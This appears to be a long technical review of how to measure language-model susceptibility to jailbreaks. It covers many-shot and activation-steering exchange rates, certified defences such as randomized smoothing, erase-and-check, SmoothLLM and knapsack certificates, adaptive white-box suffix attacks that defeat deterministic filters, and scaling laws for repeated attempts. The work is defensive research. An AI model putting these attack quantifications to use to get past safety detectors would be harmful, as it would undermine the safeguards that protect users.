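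*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can meet a 99% accuracy criterion and still fail to reproduce the text. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text, but only 0.4% when it had to generate the text by itself. Its errors were on the first two tokens, and during generation everything after them went wrong. Requiring perfect generation only modestly reduced the length of text that one vector could hold, from 1,568 tokens to an average of 1,438.

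Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with a fixed resistance for each model. With a different method of searching for the vector, SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, could reproduce 957 tokens instead of 335. The information gain rose from 1,208 bits to 3,271, which lowers the model's estimated resistance from about 27 to 10. The researchers also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. One vector controlled 119 tokens in a one-layer version of Qwen3-8B, 304 in a four-layer version and 774 in the full model. All three versions had the same number of activation dimensions, so that number can't be the only thing that determines κ.

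Exact control also damages the model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues replaced the prompt of a general-knowledge test with one of these vectors, accuracy fell almost to zero and the model gave no usable answers. A random vector had little effect. This kind of attack can make a model recite a fixed text, but an attacker who wants competent help with a harmful task needs the model's other abilities intact.

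### Adding shots and steering in log-odds

The second scale treats text and steering as two ways of changing how strongly a model favours a behaviour. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted comes from a model of belief dynamics, in which the language model weighs two possibilities: that it should answer as a certain persona, or that it shouldn't. As in Arora and colleagues' Bayesian law, the log-odds start at a baseline, b, set by the prior odds, and each shot adds evidence. If every shot added the same amount, γ, then N shots would add γN. But measured curves flatten, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth shot adds only A·n^(−α). The total over N shots is then approximately

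A·N^(1−α)/(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ now stands for A/(1−α). The discount is an empirical correction. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have α = 0 and learn as much from the hundredth shot as from the first.

The steering term depends on a different assumption, that the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations. The log-odds of the persona then rise in a straight line as the activations move along that direction. Adding the steering vector m times moves them m steps and adds a·m to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior and shots supply evidence. The full formula is

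log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Other behaviours also give some support to the idea that models treat context as evidence. For example, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that four frontier models adopted a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas. Three came from the "dark triad" (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and the others were a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The persona would answer "yes" to half of the questions in each set and "no" to the other half, so a general tendency to agree wouldn't look like adopting the persona. They combined 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 multipliers, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences of shots for each combination.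 They then fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona.

| Model | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with observed crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation with held-out probabilities was also 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few shots. It was 0.96 on a task in which models learned deliberately swapped labels for financial news, and 0.87 for harmless traits that the model already tended to show.

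These results are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the held-out test was easier than its name may suggest. The researchers held out about three neighbouring multipliers at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, so they mostly tested whether it could fill gaps between known steering strengths. They didn't test it on a new persona, a new model or a longer context. The probabilities were also close to 100% over long stretches, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. The crossover points are a better test because they lie on the steep part of the curve.

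### The exchange rate between shots and steering

Steering moves the predicted crossover point, where the log-odds reach zero. Suppose that a and γ are both 1, b is −4 and α is 0.5. The log-odds are then m − 4 + √N. Without steering, they reach zero at 16 shots, when √N is 4. With one unit of steering, √N needs to be only 3, so the crossover point falls to 9 shots. With two units it falls to 4, and with one unit in the opposite direction it rises to 25.

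In this example, one unit of steering saves an attacker seven shots. More generally, the exchange rate is the number of shots that would raise the log-odds as much as one unit of steering. For small changes, it is the effect of steering divided by the effect of one more shot:

exchange rate = a·N^α / (γ(1−α))

Here this comes to 2√N, or 8 shots per unit of multiplier at 16 shots. For a whole unit, the number of shots depends on the starting point:

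| Shots already in the context | Additional shots equal to one unit of steering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 9 |
| 64 | 17 |

The exchange rate rises because later shots add less to the log-odds, while each unit of steering adds the same amount. It would be constant only if α were zero. Anyone who claims that "this vector is worth ten shots" therefore has to specify how many shots the context already contains.

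This matters to a developer who adds a steering vector for some harmless purpose. If the vector also raises the log-odds of an unwanted behaviour by 1, an attack on the model with b = −4 needs 9 shots instead of 16. An attack on a better-defended model with b = −10 needs 81 instead of 100, which is a larger reduction in shots but a smaller percentage (19% rather than 44%).

The exchange rate also has the problems of both units, so comparing models requires converting shots to tokens and expressing the steering vector's length relative to that of the activations. For example, if a shot is 50 tokens long and the vector is a tenth as long as the activations, an exchange rate of 8 means that 400 tokens of examples have the same effect as a 10% change to the activations.

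### Where the two effects stop adding up

The formula works only at moderate multipliers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the response followed the predicted curve between −3 and 3 for the dark-triad personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even after many shots had made that answer almost certain. This can make the crossover point misleading. It normally marks where the persona takes over, but at extreme multipliers a probability of 50% means the model is answering at random.

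*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a mathematical explanation. Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so a very long steering vector outweighs everything else in them. In the limit, the output depends only on the vector, not on the prompt. Extra shots then have no effect, whereas the additive formula gives them the same effect at every multiplier.

The evidence is more favourable at moderate strengths. In the same paper's tests of eleven models, the share of answers expressing the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the multiplier rose, as the formula predicts. But in the paper's simplified mathematical model, the log-odds needn't form an exactly straight line, and the effect of steering can differ between contexts. So additivity is best treated as an approximation and checked over the range of interest.

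Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect from steering phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. In the formula, a would be about zero, and so would the exchange rate. This doesn't show that the model is safe from activation attacks, because the method may have failed to find a good vector, or the model may not represent these personas as a direction.

The effects of shots also don't always add up. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of examples from 0 to 16. For broad behaviours, a few examples produced most of the gain. For very specific ones, extra examples helped less and sometimes made the result worse. The formula can't describe this reversal, because γN^(1−α) either always rises or always falls. It would also not fit the dip in attack success that Kim and colleagues found at intermediate context lengths.

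Even where the formula fits well, it describes averages, so the exchange rate it gives may poorly predict what happens on a particular prompt. For example, on the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found, a is negative, and one unit of steering would increase the number of shots an attack needs.

### Equal effects, different activations

An exchange rate matches two changes by their effect on behaviour, but they may work differently inside the model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tested this on refusal. They gave Llama-3.2-1B up to 64 examples of an assistant answering harmful requests and compared its activations with those of the same model steered not to refuse. With 32 or 64 examples, the model began to answer harmful requests, as the steered model did. Yet its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples,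 and moved further away as examples were added.

The researchers also prove, under fairly general assumptions, that steered activations almost never exactly match those that any prompt produces. This is less surprising than it sounds, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while activations can vary continuously. The proof doesn't rule out a prompt that comes very close, or one with the same effect on behaviour. The experiment is more informative, although a long prefix of any kind would probably move the activations somewhat, whether or not it weakened refusal.

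A puzzling result from Bigelow and colleagues also supports this. They built steering vectors from prompts that contained several shots and rescaled them to the length of a vector built without any. If shots moved the activations along the steering direction, these vectors should have worked at least as well, but they had less effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that common steering methods don't reproduce the way prompts act inside a model, and that steering worked better with a different strength for each token. A single multiplier is therefore a simplification of what a prompt does.

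In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, steering can exactly match the effect of adding a token to the prompt within a single attention head. The head produces a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and a new token adds one more item to that average. Steering can produce the same result by changing an existing token so that it receives the combined weight of the old and new tokens and carries the weighted average of their information. For example, if the old token has weight 1 and the new one would have weight 3, the changed token needs a weight of 4 and must carry one part of the old information to three parts of the new.

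The length of that change could be used to convert between one token and a change to the activations. But it depends on which token is added, which token's activations the researcher changes, and the position at which the head is reading. Elsewhere in the text the match may be only approximate, and it becomes harder to preserve as more tokens are added or steered. Zhu and Zhu don't extend the proof to a whole model with many layers, so it doesn't provide a general way to convert tokens into activation changes.

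The total amount of steering across all positions is also a poor measure of dose. In their experiments across four models and five tasks, steering only a short span of tokens, sometimes just the last token of the prompt, often produced much of the effect of steering throughout the answer. A change made early can influence everything the model writes afterwards, just as an instruction in the prompt can.

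### Choosing a scale for safety behaviours

Log-odds suit most safety behaviours better than bits do. On the bits scale, a 100-token answer counts as 1,560 bits of output, but an attacker who wants a harmful answer seldom needs one exact wording. They may only need to change the model's single decision about whether to refuse.

In the example with b = −4, the probability of the unwanted behaviour rises from 1.8% to 50% after 16 shots, so its negative log-probability falls by 4.8 bits, from 5.8 to 1. If each shot is 50 tokens long and each token counts as 15.6 bits, the attacker has supplied about 12,500 bits. That gives an attack resistance of about 2,600, compared with the 8.3 that Fort found for replacing tokens. Fort searched for the most effective tokens, while the shots are ordinary text, most of which is predictable and carries far fewer than 15.6 bits per token, so the difference doesn't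 mean that the model is 300 times as safe.

Bits are more useful when the attacker needs an exact output, such as a particular web address or command. They can also help estimate how much text an attacker could dictate through images or retrieved documents, which some systems feed to the model as vectors instead of tokens. Even then, bits measure how much output an attacker can control, not how readily the model misbehaves.

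Another advantage of the log-odds scale is that it separates the baseline, b, from the response to steering, a, and the response to shots, γ. But Bigelow and colleagues tested it on yes-or-no questions about personas, not on refusals of harmful requests, and the evidence that the two effects are additive still comes mainly from their work. A researcher who applies the scale to refusal should first check that steering shifts the log-odds by about the same amount at several different numbers of shots. If it doesn't, no single exchange rate will describe the model, even at a fixed number of shots.

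## What do certified robustness bounds say about the largest possible shift?

Tests show only how far the attempted attacks move a model. A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every input within a stated distance of the original, so it puts an upper bound on worst-case susceptibility. A successful attack puts a lower bound on it. Suppose a ten-token attack lowers a detector's score for a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.4, and a certificate guarantees that no ten-token attack can push the score below 0.3. The largest possible loss is then between 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.05 to 0.06 per token. For real language models, the two bounds are much further apart.

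### Lipschitz constants

The simplest certificate is a Lipschitz constant, a number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. This is a worst-case susceptibility per unit of norm. If f is the log-odds of compliance and L is 3, no change of length 0.1 can add more than 0.3 to the log-odds, whatever its direction.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but this bound is usually far too large. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the bound allows the change to grow to about 4 billion times its original size. Growth that large would require every layer to receive exactly the kind of change it stretches most, which is unlikely.

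Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for every common way of measuring length (the p-norms). Attention compares tokens by multiplying their vectors together, so the effect of changing one token depends on how large the others are. In a simplified case with one number per token, when the token being changed is at zero, the slope of its output is roughly proportional to the variance of all the tokens. The variance is about 1 if the other tokens are at ±1 and about 10,000 if they are at ±100, so the slope grows without limit as the token values get larger.

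A finite bound exists if the inputs stay within a limited region, as a real model's embeddings do. But the bound grows with sequence length and input norm, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The guarantee is therefore weakest for long contexts, where many-shot attacks work best.

### Gaussian smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets around this problem by changing the system. The developer runs the classifier on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and averages the results. The average changes gradually even if the classifier's own output changes abruptly. The standard version, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), adds Gaussian noise and became a common tool for image classifiers.

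Let f(x) be a detector's score for how harmful a request is, between 0 and 1. The smoothed score is

g(x) = E[ f(x + σZ) ]

where Z is standard normal noise in every coordinate and σ sets its strength. The proof uses the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), which is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Like log-odds, it is zero at 50% and stretches out the scale near 0% and 100%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a short derivation.

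The first step is to write down the slope of the smoothed score in any direction u of length 1:

slope of g = (1/σ) · E[ f(x + σZ) · (Z·u) ]

The second is to ask how large this can be if all we know about the detector is that its average score is p. The expectation is largest if f equals 1 for the noise that points furthest along u and 0 for the rest. This gives

slope of g ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Finally, by the chain rule, the slope of the probit is the slope of g divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The two factors cancel, and the slope of the probit is at most 1/σ everywhere. A change δ can therefore move it by no more than ‖δ‖/σ:

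|Φ⁻¹(g(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(g(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖ / σ

If the detector flags requests that score above 0.5, its decision can't flip until the probit reaches zero. The certified radius, the distance within which the decision is safe, is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A bound based on the steepest possible slope on the probability scale would certify only about half that distance. That slope is 0.40/σ, or 0.80 per unit of norm in this example, and a straight line that steep would take the score from 0.99 to 0.5 within 0.61 units.

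The limit of 1/σ is a true worst-case rate and doesn't depend on the classifier. More noise lowers the limit but makes the input harder to read. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.04. The developer has to estimate p from samples, which also limits the radius. If the detector flags all of 1,000 noisy copies, the 99% lower confidence bound on p is 0.9954, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 1.30.

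A developer could add such noise to a language model's embeddings or activations. The bound would then cover attacker-chosen directions as well as random ones, unlike the measured responses to steering. But the radius would have the same unit problem as a steering vector.

### Erasing tokens

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text because tokens are discrete. For this reason, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses random ablation, which removes parts of the prompt, instead of additive noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed an earlier method, erase-and-check, which removes tokens systematically and works with any filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then with the last token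 removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It treats the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter will check it. This proves that the detection rate under attack is at least as high as the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured that second rate without using any adversarial prompts. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task.

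Without erasure, an automated attack cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero with 12 tokens, an average loss of 8.3 percentage points per token. With erasure, the certified loss is zero for any suffix up to the chosen limit, but there is no guarantee past that limit.

Raising the limit takes a lot of computation. For suffixes, the number of checks grows linearly with the limit, so covering a 70,000-token attack would take 70,000 runs of the filter. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the number of combinations grows exponentially. With DistilBERT, checking one prompt took 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. Each extra check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. The Llama 2 version wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts at a limit of 20 tokens. The guarantee covers only text added to a request that the filter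 already recognises as harmful, so it does not apply if the attacker rewords the request.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to the characters of a prompt. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, runs the language model on all of them, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. It works because machine-generated attack suffixes are fragile. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten.

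The certificate assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if k or more of its characters change and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. Under the assumption, this is the probability that the random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix. With N copies, the defence succeeds if at least half of them fail to jailbreak the model:

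probability of success = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Unlike in the other certificates, k here describes how fragile a particular attack is, not how much text an attacker may add. The guarantee doesn't cover a less fragile suffix of the same length, so it isn't an upper bound on what all suffixes of a given length can do.

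Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, and found that it was too strict. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed and never quite reached zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve was

attack success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which drops below 5% at six changed characters but levels off at 1.3%. They therefore relax the assumption: once k characters have changed, the attack may still work with probability up to ε. This multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε.

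The effect depends greatly on ε. Suppose k = 8 and a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix is copied ten times, with 10% of the characters changed in each copy. Each copy then has about an 86% chance of having at least eight suffix characters changed.

| Chance that the attack survives eight or more changes (ε) | Guaranteed success of the defence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 99.6% |
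| 50% | 45% |

A few surviving copies hardly matter, because the vote corrects for them. But if half survive, the guarantee is worse than a coin toss. The value of ε comes from tests on known attacks, so the result is a forecast for similar attacks and doesn't bound the effect of new ones.

Jailbreaks that work through their meaning are an obvious case of high ε, because a made-up scenario still makes sense with a few typing errors. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks of this kind on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The erase-and-check rate was the same whether the defence could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. These attacks have no separate suffix to remove, so erasing more text never uncovers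 a plain harmful request.

The theorems remain true, but their conditions don't hold for such attacks. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, from 24% to 38%. That was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, so chance may explain part of it. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of certificate.

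*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, including those that treat the language model as a black box.

### The knapsack certificate

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. They smooth a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to label requests safe or unsafe. They mask each token of a request, or replace it with another token, with probability β. A second model tries to repair the damaged text, and the detector then labels the result. The smoothed score is the share of noisy copies that the detector labels unsafe after repair.

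The certificate must hold for every possible change of d tokens, but it uses only one fact about the detector, its score p on the original request. The bound is therefore calculated for the worst detector that could have produced this score. Every noisy text has one probability of arising from the original request and another of arising from the altered one. The worst detector flags texts in order, starting with those most likely under the original relative to the altered version, until their total probability under the original reaches p.

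This is a version of the knapsack problem. The task is to choose texts whose total probability under the original request reaches a fixed amount, while keeping their total probability under the altered request as low as possible. The solution is to take the texts with the lowest ratio of altered to original probability first, until they reach the fixed amount. The total probability of the chosen texts under the altered request is the guaranteed score. With Gaussian noise in place of masking, the same procedure gives the formula derived above.

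For masking, the answer is very simple. The original and altered requests can produce the same noisy text only if the mask hides all d of the changed tokens, which happens with probability β^d. The worst detector flags all the other texts first, and they contribute nothing to the score of the altered request. What remains is

guaranteed score = β^d − (1 − p)

or zero if this is negative. With β = 0.1, the guarantee disappears quickly:

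| Score on the original request | After 1 substitution | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Even a perfect score can't guarantee more than 0.1 after one substitution, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 has a certified radius of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use a threshold of 0.000046, which means the detector blocks a request if it flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies. To choose this threshold, they ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If it flags none of a prompt's copies, the 99% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate for that prompt is 0.000046. Because they used the same prompts to set the threshold, this bound isn't an independent estimate of how often the system would block harmless requests.

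With random replacement and β = 0.1, the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests was 2.02 substitutions for a GPT-4o detector, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. The radius depends heavily on the threshold. Across six combinations of detector and noise, the average radius with masking was 1.64 at the chosen threshold, 0.89 at a threshold of 0.01, and zero at 0.1. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs.

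These requests were short, and changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, so only a small radius is meaningful. The researchers estimated how many tokens carry the harmful meaning in each request. On average, a request was sure to remain harmful after losing up to 2.12 tokens. By this standard, the GPT-4o detector's radius of two is close to the largest that makes sense.

The certificate falls further behind for longer prompts. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times and certified a Llama-3-8B detector with random replacement and β = 0.25. They also calculated a ceiling for this kind of smoothing. Random noise sometimes alters every token that carries the harmful meaning, which caps the original score and therefore the radius.

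| Copies of the request in the prompt | Certified radius | Ceiling for this kind of smoothing | Substitutions that leave the prompt harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

The certified radius stays within about 1.3 substitutions of its ceiling, so most of the widening gap comes from the smoothing rather than the knapsack calculation. Lengthening a prompt by repetition is also a favourable case, because every copy contains the whole request. A single harmful sentence in a long document would be harder.

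### The suffix setting

Chen and colleagues report a larger average radius, 6.41 substitutions, for a Llama-3-8B detector in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. They left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added padding at the end, and applied random replacement with β = 0.25 to the rest. The figure counts substitutions within that region and doesn't mean that the detector can withstand any suffix of six tokens.

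Much of this radius comes from the settings. With masking, a perfect score guarantees a score of at least β^d after d substitutions. For β = 0.25, this bound is 0.000061 at seven substitutions and 0.000015 at eight, so no detector can have a radius above seven at a threshold of 0.000046. The measured average was 6.57. With β raised to 0.5, the limit is 14 and the measured average was 12.35.

At β = 1, the radius is infinite because the noise destroys everything after the first ten tokens. Nothing an attacker writes there can affect the detector, but the detector will still flag the prompt if the user adds a request not to answer it. A larger certified radius can therefore mean that a detector ignores more of its input.

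### From a radius to a rate

A radius becomes a susceptibility if we divide the largest loss that the certificate allows by the number of substitutions. Suppose that a smoothed detector gives a request a score of 0.98, and a certificate guarantees that the score stays above 0.5 for up to two substitutions. The average loss is then at most

(0.98 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.24 per substitution

In log-odds, the limit is 3.89 ÷ 2, or 1.95 per substitution. This limits only the average, since the first substitution could cause the whole loss and the second none. The Gaussian certificate is stronger in this respect because it limits the slope at every point.

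This example assumes a stronger guarantee than current text certificates provide. Achieving it with masking would require β² − 0.02 to be at least 0.5, so β would have to be at least 0.72. The detector would then have to flag 98% of copies with nearly three-quarters of their tokens masked.

A more realistic case is a score of 0.995 with β = 0.1. After two substitutions, the guaranteed score is 0.01 − 0.005, or 0.005. That is above Chen and colleagues' threshold, so the detector is still guaranteed to block the request. The score can fall by an average of at most (0.995 − 0.005) ÷ 2, or 0.495, per substitution. Without any certificate, the limit would be 0.4975, because a score can't fall below zero, so the certificate lowers the limit only slightly.

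Log-odds are somewhat more informative. Two substitutions can lower the score from 5.3 to no less than −5.3, or 5.3 per substitution, whereas the fall could be unlimited without a certificate. The certified bound would still allow those two substitutions to multiply the odds against detection by about 40,000.

### What the certificates cover

If a developer places a certified detector in front of a chat model, the certificate guarantees that the detector will block certain altered requests, but it doesn't limit how the chat model responds to requests that get through. Chen and colleagues describe how to apply their method to the chat model's own answers, using a judge to label each answer safe or unsafe. They expect useful certificates of this kind to be hard to obtain because the guaranteed scores fall so quickly. With their usual settings, no certificate can guarantee a safe answer even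 half the time after one substitution.

Their certificates also cover only substitutions. Inserting or deleting a token changes the prompt's length, which the proof doesn't allow. Erase-and-check covers insertions but not substitutions, so its limit of 20 tokens can't be ranked against a radius of two substitutions.

The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. One substitution can make a harmful request harmless, and a request can be completely reworded without changing its meaning. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to repair the noisy text in one test, the average radius for masking rose to 2.76, above the 2.12 substitutions that are sure to leave a request harmful. They suggest that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the surrounding words even after the original harmful content is gone. The certificate is valid,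 but it guarantees only that the detector will keep flagging the request, whether or not the request is still harmful.

Beyond the radius, a certificate gives no information. The detector's decision might flip at the next substitution or hold for another hundred.

### The gap between attacks and certificates

Chen and colleagues also looked for the worst case by attacking the system in white-box tests, where the attacker has full access to the model and its defences. They used an automated search to try to find a 20-token suffix that would defeat the whole defended system. They tested 50 harmful requests on three open models and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a fixed list of phrases. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B with those of a weaker test, in which the attacker prepared the suffix against the undefended model.

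| Defence | Refusals, attacker had no access to the defence | Refusals, attacker had full access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Protective text tuned against attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking | 100% | 80% |

The deterministic defences, which treat the same input the same way every time, looked almost perfect in the weaker test but failed in the stronger one. Across all three models and four such defences, the refusal rate in the stronger test was 0% in eleven of twelve cases and 2% in the other. If a model refuses every plain request, a fall to 0% over 20 tokens is a loss of at least 5 percentage points per token.

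The quality of a lower bound of this kind depends on the search that produced it. In a separate comparison with a fixed budget, the search succeeded 88% of the time when it took the defence into account and 8% when it didn't. A tester who used only the weaker version would have judged the system about a tenth as vulnerable.

For the same reason, the refusal rates of 80% and 82% don't show that randomised defences are safe. Randomness makes it hard to measure a search's progress, so the search can miss attacks that exist. Chen and colleagues consider these figures very loose and would expect a determined attacker to do much better, because twenty tokens are enough to change the apparent meaning of a request.

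Robustness certificates don't bound how far 20 added tokens can shift a chat model's answers, because they only cover a detector's decisions under a few substitutions. For random token replacement on Llama-3-8B, the true worst-case refusal rate could be anywhere from 0% to 82%.

Stronger attacks could narrow this range from above, but narrowing it from below is harder because the knapsack bound is already the best possible given only the detector's score on the original request. A better bound would need more information about the detector, and Chen and colleagues suggest using its scores on several related inputs or a Lipschitz limit on how quickly its output can change.

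## How do repeated attempts, computing effort and unusual text enter the measure?

A rate per token describes a single input, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the probability of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99.99% after 1,000. If real attacks followed the formula, attempts would be an ideal unit, because each one would multiply the probability that the attacker had still not succeeded by 1 − p, and p alone would describe the whole curve.

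Measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. With a 4.7% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for 10 and 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula predicts a success rate above 99% after 30 attempts.

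### Why extra attempts bring diminishing returns

The formula overestimates success because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests in a test succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts only 43% of the requests have succeeded, and that figure can never pass 50%.

A smooth spread of difficulty produces a power law. If the success probabilities of different requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken after k attempts is

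∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. Putting the average probability of 50% into the simple formula would leave only 0.1% unbroken after 10. The easy requests fall first, and those left after k attempts mostly have a p below about 1/k. For other spreads of difficulty, the unbroken share can fall roughly as k^(−ν), with a smaller exponent ν when more of the requests are nearly unbreakable. The effect of one more attempt then depends on how many came before it, as it does with shots.

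### Two theories of repeated attempts

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a condition under which growth becomes faster than a power law. It depends on the best-protected requests. Write the highest probability of a safe answer that any request approaches as e^(−μ). After many attempts,

share unbroken ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of failing at each attempt, μ is about 0.01. The exponential factor is then 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00005 after 1,000, and it soon has more effect than the power law.

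Halder and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly from Llama and OLMo models, with and without adversarial text in the prompt. Without it, the share of requests that had not yet produced an unsafe answer fell as a power law in the number of samples. With it, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became closer to an exponential, while the curve for GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to a power law. They explain this with a simplified model from physics in which possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe. In this model, adversarial text shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters, and a strong enough shift gives every request some minimum chance of an unsafe answer.

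Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of this picture. Biroli's trap model treats an unsafe answer as an escape over a barrier:

p = e^(−α − η/T), capped at 1

Here α is a fixed barrier for each request, η is a barrier that changes with each random variation of the prompt, and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's answers are. Averaged over variations, each request has an effective barrier E and succeeds with probability e^(−E) per attempt. Across requests, E roughly follows a bell curve, so after N attempts

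share unbroken ≈ average of exp(−N · e^(−E))

Very high barriers are rarer under a bell curve than a fixed power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The trap model was fitted to at most 100 variations per request on two Qwen models. It predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while a rival law with a fixed exponent was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

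Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the limited number of requests in a test. Once the attacker has broken nearly every request except the hardest, the curve describes that request alone, and a single request follows the simple formula. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the trap model until its hardest request determined the curve, which happened later in larger subsets.

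### What would settle the disagreement

If the minimum chance is real, an attacker can expect to break even the hardest request within roughly 1/μ attempts. If it appears only because the test included too few harmful requests, a longer list would include some that take many more attempts to break.

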